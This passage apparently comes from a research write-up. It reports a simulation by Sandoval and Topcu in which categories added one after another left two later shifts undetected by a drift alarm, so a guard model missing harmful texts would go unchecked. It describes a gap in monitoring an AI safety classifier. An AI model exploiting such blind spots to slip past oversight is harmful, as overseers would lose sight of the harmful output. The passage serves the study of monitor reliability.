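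Sandoval and Topcu simulated all the changes in traffic, and each involved a single category that grew on a fixed schedule. When they added several categories one after another, two of the later ones never set off the alarm. Without an alarm, nobody would have collected the labels needed to check whether the guard model was missing harmful texts.
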